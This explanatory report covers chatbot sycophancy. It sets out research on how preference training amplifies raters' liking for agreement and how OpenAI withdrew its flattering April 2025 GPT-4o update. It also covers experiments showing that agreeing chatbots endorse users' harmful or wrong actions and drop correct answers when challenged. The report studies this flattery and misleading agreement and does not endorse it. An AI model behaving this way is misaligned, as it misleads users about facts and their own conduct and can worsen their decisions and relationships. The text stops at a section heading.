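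Interviewees tended to verify a chatbot's answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed, but often didn't check answers that felt right. Someone who does this will find more faults in answers that disagree with her, even if both kinds are equally flawed, and may conclude from experience that answers that agree with her are more reliable. Many interviewees also enjoyed the chatbots' affirming tone, including compliments such as "great question".

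Columbia Journalism Review describes similar views in another interview study, of 20 people. All of them preferred using AI to going directly to a news publisher, and participants described AI as less biased and more convenient. Interviews like these help show how people reason, but the samples are too small and selective to show how common each view is.

Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*, a poll of 1,000 American adults in June 2025, comes closest to a national figure. Thirty-nine per cent said that generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said that it is, and 26% were unsure. However, choosing "yes" meant agreeing that everything depends on how people use AI, and choosing "no" meant agreeing that AI comes with assumptions however people use it. Someone could choose "yes" because she thinks AI can do good or harm, and have no view on whether its political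 answers are slanted. Verasight also did not ask whether people wanted AI to be neutral. None of these studies put that question directly to a representative sample, so the surveys about impartial news have no good equivalent for chatbots.

### How much the answers reveal

In PRISM, 729 people asked for truthfulness and nobody asked for the opposite, but they didn't have to give anything up to ask for it. When everyone would say they want something if asked, the number who mention it mostly reflects how many had it in mind. In late 2023, news stories about chatbots inventing facts may have made people think of truthfulness. The count doesn't measure how much friendliness, speed or agreement people would give up for a more accurate answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recommend telling people about such trade-offs when asking what they want.

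People may also say what they think will sound good to researchers. Wanting the truth is more respectable than wanting a chatbot to take one's side, so surveys probably understate the wish for agreement. Still, one person in PRISM asked for answers that matched their religious views, while others asked AI to challenge their opinions. Participants also disagreed widely about whether AI should reflect users' values at all. People do seem to differ in how much agreement they want, and an average hides those differences.

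The larger problem is that "unbiased" can mean at least three things. According to Brookings, researchers themselves have no widely accepted definition of neutrality. In PRISM and the interviews, people used such words to ask for quite different answers:

- **No opinion.** The chatbot should give information and leave the decision to the user. Asked whether the United States should tighten its gun laws, it would decline to say.
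- **Both sides.** The chatbot should present the main positions and let the user compare them. This is what several American interviewees wanted from chatbots, and it is the balanced answer in the gun-law example.
- **The correct answer.** The chatbot should report the truth even if it is unpopular or offends people. If the evidence favours one side, it should say so.

Someone who wants the correct answer may see a balanced one as biased, because it treats a weak case as equal to a strong one. A person convinced that the evidence supports stricter gun laws can ask for an unbiased answer, choose the one that agrees with them and see no inconsistency. PRISM participants also disagreed about which bias should be removed from AI. Some objected to a white, male, Eurocentric viewpoint and others to a "woke" one.

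Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by showing people examples of each kind of answer and asking which they would call unbiased, before measuring which they prefer.

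## How raters' liking for agreement reaches the model, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that agrees much more often than the raters would choose. Researchers have looked for this effect in several preference datasets since 2023, and OpenAI saw a similar effect with its own users in April 2025.

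### What raters rewarded

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that training on human judgments might produce answers that appeal to raters but are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They showed that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. They then looked for a cause in the preference data.

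They used part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote a message to a chatbot, read two replies and chose the better one. The crowdworkers were therefore judging replies that might match their own views. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies, but it did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

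Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of about 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature scored +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

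P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = weight₁ × score₁ + … + weight₂₃ × score₂₃.

Each weight estimates how much a feature matters when the others are equal. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A large reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features predicted choices nearly as well.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points, so raters choosing between two otherwise equal replies would split about 56 to 44 at most. The analysis didn't separate sycophancy from warranted agreement.

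A second experiment dealt only with misconceptions. The researchers collected 266, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each, a user stated the belief and asked for comment. The possible replies were a persuasive paragraph that agreed, a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me", and a correction that explained the mistake.

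The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but at the hardest level the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing reply was a paragraph of argument and the bare correction was a single sentence, so the 95% figure may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement.

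Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the false beliefs themselves, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade people, not that people like to hear their own views.

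The researchers also tried starting each conversation with a request from the user to tell the truth and ignore her opinions. With that request, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. So a stated preference can affect the score if it is part of the conversation, but most users presumably don't start with such a request.

### Later tests of the same idea

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They took conversations in which the user had made a claim and had an AI model judge how far each reply agreed with the claim and whether the claim was valid. The model's judgements matched human labels in about 92% of test cases. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between replies that usually come from different models, and Community Alignment,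 which recruited raters in five countries to study how values differ.

| | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | How often the more agreeing reply won when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Its values for the first two datasets are close to what Sharma and colleagues found. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not hold other qualities equal in these totals, so some of the replies that agreed more may have won because they were better in other ways.

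Much of this agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, raters in all three datasets more often preferred the reply that agreed more, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the reply that resisted such claims. Whether raters reward flattery therefore depends on the group and the subject, and probably also on the instructions they receive.

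Developers now use AI models for some of the comparisons that crowdworkers used to make, and these AI judges may favour agreement more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic version of an answer about half the time, showing no overall preference, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

AI models may become too agreeable partly because of how they interpret pleasant-sounding values. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that "validate" users' views. Those for "social harmony" favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when users were factually wrong. The researchers trained copies of a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and other copies on the opposite criteria. After a thousand training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately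 in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%, whereas the gap after ten steps was only 0.3 points. The researchers had picked these values because they expected an effect. Among values picked at random, some made the model agree inappropriately more often and others less often.

### How training magnifies a small preference

A small preference for agreement among raters, such as a split of 55 to 45, can become a large one in the model if the developer optimises hard for the resulting scores.

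Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but A agrees with the user and gets a bonus of 0.2 for it. The formula gives A a 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%, chance of being preferred. A bonus of 0.24 would raise that to 56%, which is about the largest effect of any single feature in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

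The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Left unchecked, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the old ones. A small β lets the chatbot move further in pursuit of reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when comparing two answers, which leaves

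new odds of A against B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

With a bonus of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. For a model that agreed half the time, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to 1 to 7.4 to 1, so it now agrees about 88% of the time. It gives the answer that doesn't agree about one time in eight, although nearly half of the raters preferred that answer.

The result depends heavily on β. The model would agree 55% of the time at β = 1, the same as the raters, and 98% of the time at β = 0.05. The starting point also matters. At β = 0.1, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 7%. The 52% in Community Alignment corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1, which would still raise an evenly split model's agreement to 73% at the same β.

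Mixing raters with opposite opinions does not stop a chatbot from learning to agree with users. Suppose half the raters favour stricter gun laws, half oppose them, and all slightly prefer answers that take their side. Their votes cancel out on whether the chatbot should argue for stricter laws, but both groups reward it for arguing whatever the user already believes, and those votes add up. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make this point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the answers, as in the HH-RLHF dataset, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs.

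By the same arithmetic, training can reduce sycophancy. If a correction gets 0.3 for being truthful and the agreeing answer gets 0.2 for agreeing, the agreeing answer is 0.1 behind. At β = 0.1, a model that started out agreeing 50% of the time would then agree only 27% of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the top-scoring answer from a larger and larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

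This helps to explain a mixed result from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chatbot became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during full reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what the user liked.

Training only approximates the formula, and real answers differ in many ways at once. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with unusually high scores can also influence the model more than the average score does. The 88% therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

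### Sycophancy that raters did not ask for

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference data never reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose training data are public. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly and then told it, in various ways, that it was wrong. It gave up the correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after.

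The researchers searched some 260,000 preference pairs for conversations of this kind and found 11 in which a user corrected a fact. The chatbot did not give in sycophantically in any of them. OLMo's sycophancy seems to have come from which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and OLMo learned to do the same while learning the large model's other qualities. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%.

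Some sycophancy appears before models are trained on human ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards a claim in the question, more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than the text-prediction model it was built from.

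In one family of models, Tülu 3, the habit of agreeing with users was strongest after the model had learned from example answers and before preference training, which then reduced it. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so they are weak evidence of how a large chatbot handles a conversation about gun laws, but they do show that raters are not the only cause.

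### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involved several changes at once, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

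By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version of GPT‑4o, a process that took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

According to the longer post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

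The earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the existing signals score agreeing answers 0.1 lower than others, so that at β = 0.1 a model that started at 50% would agree 27% of the time. If the clicks then add 0.3 in favour of agreement, agreeing answers score 0.2 higher and the model agrees 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a new signal need not be large to reverse a model's behaviour.

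OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the clicks. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test. When they put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, all 14 models inappropriately agreed with the user more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference.

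Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had tested specifically for sycophancy, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025. They report that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the spring model was "too eager to keep the conversation going". The company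 overruled that team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

### What OpenAI's signals measured

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks came from users who chose to rate answers, and these users may like agreement more than others do. A click also doesn't show whether the user recognised the flattery.

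Return rates in an A/B test are closer to revealed preferences, but users don't choose between the two versions. If more people come back to the new one, the reason might be its flattery, better memory or fresher information, which all arrived in the same update.

The expert testers applied a different standard. They knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Of the evidence available before the launch, their unease came closest to showing how the model measured up to a stated preference, although that preference was OpenAI's and not the users'.

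OpenAI's first post blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That fits the idea that people enjoy agreement at first and later regret it. The Times's reporting makes this explanation less convincing, because return visits, which take longer to observe than clicks, also favoured the flattering model. If users had mistaken flattery for good judgment, they would have had no reason to stay away. To measure long-term satisfaction, a company would have to ask users later how the model's advice had worked out.

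Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The cases were not limited to the days of the April update, and they do not show how often such crises happen. But even a much larger number would barely change an average across hundreds of millions of users.

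Users in the test liked a version that OpenAI judged unacceptable after a weekend of general use. One possible explanation is that test users saw only their own conversations. A person told that her business plan is brilliant may reasonably take the praise as evidence that the plan is good. Once everyone has the same chatbot and people compare its answers, she can learn that it says this about nearly every plan, so its praise tells her little about hers. OpenAI has not published data that would test this explanation.

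OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. Users would be able to choose from several default personalities. This would let them state a preference directly, although someone who chooses a "supportive" personality may not realise that it could also make the chatbot less likely to correct them.

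### The protests of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update more than three months earlier, so these people missed a different version of GPT-4o. That version may still have been more agreeable than its replacement, GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less agreeable. Agreement could therefore have been part of what people missed.

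Users had many reasons to miss GPT-4o besides its agreeableness. Its tone was familiar, and people had built routines and long-running conversations around it. OpenAI also removed it without giving them time to adjust, and people often object to losing a product they know, even when its replacement is as good. The protesters were a self-selected group, so their number is weak evidence of what most users preferred.

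Paying for a subscription to get GPT-4o back is still stronger evidence of preference than a thumbs-up in one respect, because the user gave up money for it. The payment shows how much the user valued the whole product, but not which part of it they were paying for.

A blind comparison could show whether former GPT-4o users missed its warm tone or its agreement. Researchers could give them two unlabelled chatbots, one with GPT-4o's warm tone that corrected their mistakes and one with a plainer tone that agreed with them more. If most chose the warm one, they had probably missed the tone. If most chose the plainer one, the protests would be much stronger evidence that people like agreement for its own sake, especially if the users could also tell which chatbot was more likely to correct them.

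## Personal advice: which chatbot people rate highest and choose

Experiments on personal advice can partly separate the appeal of a chatbot's tone from the appeal of its agreement, because researchers can vary how friendly it sounds and whether it takes the user's side. In these experiments, people rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side, and just over half choose it when they can compare it with others. Their reasons have more to do with feeling understood than with getting useful advice.

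### How often chatbots take the user's side

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford University (2026). She and her colleagues published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in Science in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

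The researchers used 3,027 everyday requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases and endorsed the harmful or dishonest acts 47% of the time.

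Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats it as a relative difference ("49 percent more likely"). On the everyday requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of the 48, 51 and 47 points from the three sets of messages. The Decoder reports that individual models were between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.

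The percentages for the everyday requests and the harmful acts leave out the many replies that neither endorsed the action nor objected to it. The median model took a clear side on only 885 of the requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements. Counting all replies, a typical model therefore endorsed roughly a quarter of the actions in the everyday requests and a tenth of the harmful ones. These shares are less alarming than 87% and 47%, although people often read a noncommittal reply as quiet approval.

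### Higher ratings, fewer apologies

Cheng and colleagues then fixed their main analyses in advance and ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or objected to it. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an agreeing or disagreeing chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeing chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

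| Effect of agreement, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute (tone varied) | Imagined dispute (supposed author varied) | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
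| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the agreeing adviser better on every measure, by roughly half a point to a point. Agreement had a larger effect on how they judged their own conduct than on these ratings. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose adviser had disagreed with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had agreed.

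All the effects were smallest for people's own conflicts. Someone who has lived through a quarrel has probably settled on a view of it, which one conversation may not change much. These conflicts also had no Reddit verdict, and some participants may have been in the right. If so, the agreement was warranted, and perhaps the higher ratings were too.

One of the experiments with imagined disputes helps with the question that the GPT-4o protests left open, because it varied the chatbot's tone as well as whether it agreed with the user. Some replies were warm, informal and human-like, while others were neutral and machine-like. Agreement raised perceived quality, trust in the chatbot's ability and intention to return, but tone by itself had no detectable effect on any of them. People in this experiment seem to have rewarded the chatbot for taking their side rather than for being friendly. Agreement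 raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

In the other experiment with imagined disputes, participants who were told that a person had written the reply rated it higher and trusted its author more than those who thought it came from an AI. Yet the reply changed both groups' judgements of the dispute by about the same amount, which suggests that people can be sceptical of AI advice in general and still be swayed by it.

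The researchers also asked these participants how objective the adviser seemed. Agreement had a stronger effect on those who thought it was objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. This fits with participants' descriptions of agreeing chatbots as objective or fair. But participants judged objectivity after reading the reply, so those whom the reply had already convinced may have called the adviser objective for that reason. The result therefore doesn't show that people are less critical of advice when they think the adviser is impartial.

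Because these experiments had no neutral condition, the results can't separate how much people liked agreement from how much they disliked criticism. The same problem affects the findings on apologies. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), they report that one conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them, but the result suggests that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from disagreeing chatbots making people reconsider.

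### Choosing between three chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues also had people choose among three chatbots, all created from the same version of GPT-4o. One agreed with users, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned users' reasoning. Each of 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each chatbot, knowing them only as Models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

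Of the 500 people, 273 (54.6%) chose the agreeing chatbot. Judging by the test statistic the researchers report, one of the other two chatbots got 125 votes and the other got 102. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the true share who prefer the agreeing chatbot could be anywhere from just over half to nearly 60%. Neither the order in which people tried the chatbots nor the subject they discussed made a detectable difference.

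People who picked the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the others to say their chatbot understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. But the three groups were about equally likely to say their chatbot gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot cited objective advice more often than those who picked the agreeing one.

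If people had chosen the agreeing chatbot mainly because they mistook it for an impartial one, they should have mentioned objectivity more often in their reasons. Their reasons are therefore some evidence against this explanation for personal advice, even though people in political experiments have tended to see agreeing chatbots as unbiased. But they don't establish that people knowingly chose a slanted chatbot while wanting an impartial one. Someone who says "it understood me" may not think the chatbot was slanted, and nobody asked these participants beforehand whether they wanted an impartial adviser.

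The same researchers did measure stated preferences in 228 other people, who each described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be in a conversation about it. Some rated support from a person close to them and others rated support from an AI chatbot. Emotional support (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) mattered much more to people when they came from someone close. Practical information was about equally important from either.

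Agreeing chatbots got higher ratings for the kinds of support that people had said mattered less from AI. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot. Those with the agreeing one rated it higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), but not detectably higher for information.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between what people say they want from AI and what an agreeing chatbot provides. The gap is weaker than it sounds, because someone can think that sympathy matters more from a friend and still welcome it from a chatbot. The people who chose between the three chatbots also could not choose a friend instead, so they weren't choosing AI over human support.

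The design of the neutral chatbot raises another doubt. GPT-4o tends to validate users even when it isn't instructed to, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating or affirming language from its replies. Although all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, this step may also have removed ordinary kindness, such as acknowledging that a situation sounds painful. Some people may have picked the agreeing chatbot for being the most sympathetic of the three rather than for agreeing with them.

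### Three weeks of advice

The appeal of agreement might fade with use if people come to regret it. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They picked from topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so uncritical agreement could do some harm.

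Throughout the study, people with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They were also more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense that the chatbot understood them grew slightly, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

People in every group were still more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to AI. But the difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for people with the agreeing chatbot than for those with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had one conversation with the agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26).

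People with the agreeing chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the chatbot left users feeling almost as understood as the people in their lives did, which made those people seem less special. The measure was exploratory and the difference was about a fifth of a point, so the finding needs to be replicated.

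These results don't settle whether users would regret their choice, because the researchers did not ask them afterwards which kind of chatbot they would rather have had. Users might not have been able to answer well, since someone could find dinner with friends slightly disappointing and never connect it with the chatbot. Of the people with a chatbot, 84% completed all 12 conversations, but that doesn't mean much because the researchers paid them a bonus for doing so.

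### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people each choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it once with a chatbot. Some used a chatbot that validated their views, others used one that challenged them, and the rest used a popular model on its default settings. Lee (2026) describes the results for a Korean audience in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

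People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort. Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone later made better decisions. Longer messages are also weak evidence of learning, because a person whose view is challenged has more to reply to.

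Each participant talked to only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly turned down one that would teach them more, and those who enjoyed being validated couldn't tell what they had missed. The result therefore doesn't prove that people prefer flattery to learning.

The default and validating models were similar in how much people liked them, enjoyed the conversation and put thought into it. This matches Cheng's remark to Stanford University that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong". If users rarely meet a chatbot that challenges them, developers can't conclude from ordinary usage figures, such as return visits, that users prefer agreement to criticism.

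Some people act on what these default models tell them. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. About 18% of those 449 said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not record whether the AI had agreed with what they already wanted to do.

### Users who notice the flattery

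Some users recognise this behaviour and work against it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from July to December 2025. They searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments.

Many users spotted sycophancy from stock praise, such as a reply that called every question excellent. Others ran informal tests. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. People also put the same question to several chatbots, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed to suit them. Their judgements weren't always reliable. One user remembered the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile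 with the fact that OpenAI withdrew an April update for flattery.

Users who disliked the agreement often tried to avoid it. They wrote standing instructions asking ChatGPT to challenge them, or worded questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Some skimmed past the compliments, while others moved to a different chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. These are choices too, and they favour honesty over agreement. An experiment that offers only ready-made chatbots would miss people who prefer to adjust the one they have.

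Others wanted the affirmation. People dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health described it as support they couldn't get elsewhere, and some said it had saved their lives. One user said they liked a lot of affirmation and suggested that this might be why everyone else was getting irritating replies. That person knew what the chatbot was doing and preferred it, so they weren't mistaken, and as far as anyone can tell, their preference didn't conflict with a stated wish for neutrality.

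One forum user regretted believing ChatGPT's praise, which had convinced them that a project would succeed. They lost all motivation when they realised that ChatGPT routinely flattered people and had not really assessed the project. Without that discovery, they might have kept giving the chatbot high ratings.

Using rough word counts, the researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and 9% expressed serious concern. The near tie means little, because the word lists can misread comments and the period covered includes the protests over GPT-4o's removal. The search also favoured people who had noticed the behaviour, since someone who took flattery for sound advice would have had no reason to post about it.

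### Whether these choices contradict a wish for truth

The choice experiment is the best evidence here that people favour agreement, but 45.4% of its participants chose something else. The claim that people prefer sycophantic chatbots is therefore too strong, even for this group of Americans talking about personal problems. A chatbot designed to please the majority would give nearly half of the participants a style that was not their first choice.

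People who did choose agreement can still want truthful answers without contradicting themselves. Some PRISM participants asked for kindness and support, so comfort is also something people say they want. The woman who asked for an unbiased answer about gun laws might want a chatbot to take her side after an argument with her sister, but still expect it to tell her the correct dose of a medicine. There may be no fact about who was right in the argument, or none that a chatbot could establish from her account alone.

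The wish for comfort doesn't explain everything, though. A reply can be sympathetic and still tell someone to apologise, but in imagined disputes, agreement raised the ratings of replies and a warm tone alone did not. Tone may matter more to people who are upset about a real quarrel, since they have more need of comfort.

Even advice about a quarrel depends partly on facts, such as what the other person probably thought and how they might respond to an apology. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A woman who wants the truth would presumably want to hear that perspective, but she is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a reply that makes her feel understood. If she rates that reply highly, she may be getting less of the truth than she asked for, which makes it harder to decide whether developers should honour her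 choice.

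## Political discussion: when agreement passes for neutrality

In personal advice, people who picked a chatbot that agreed with them tended to say that it understood them. In political discussion, people also tend to judge a chatbot unbiased when it takes their side and badly biased when it challenges them. People can therefore ask for a neutral answer, get a slanted one and believe it is neutral.

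### Agreeing chatbots seem unbiased

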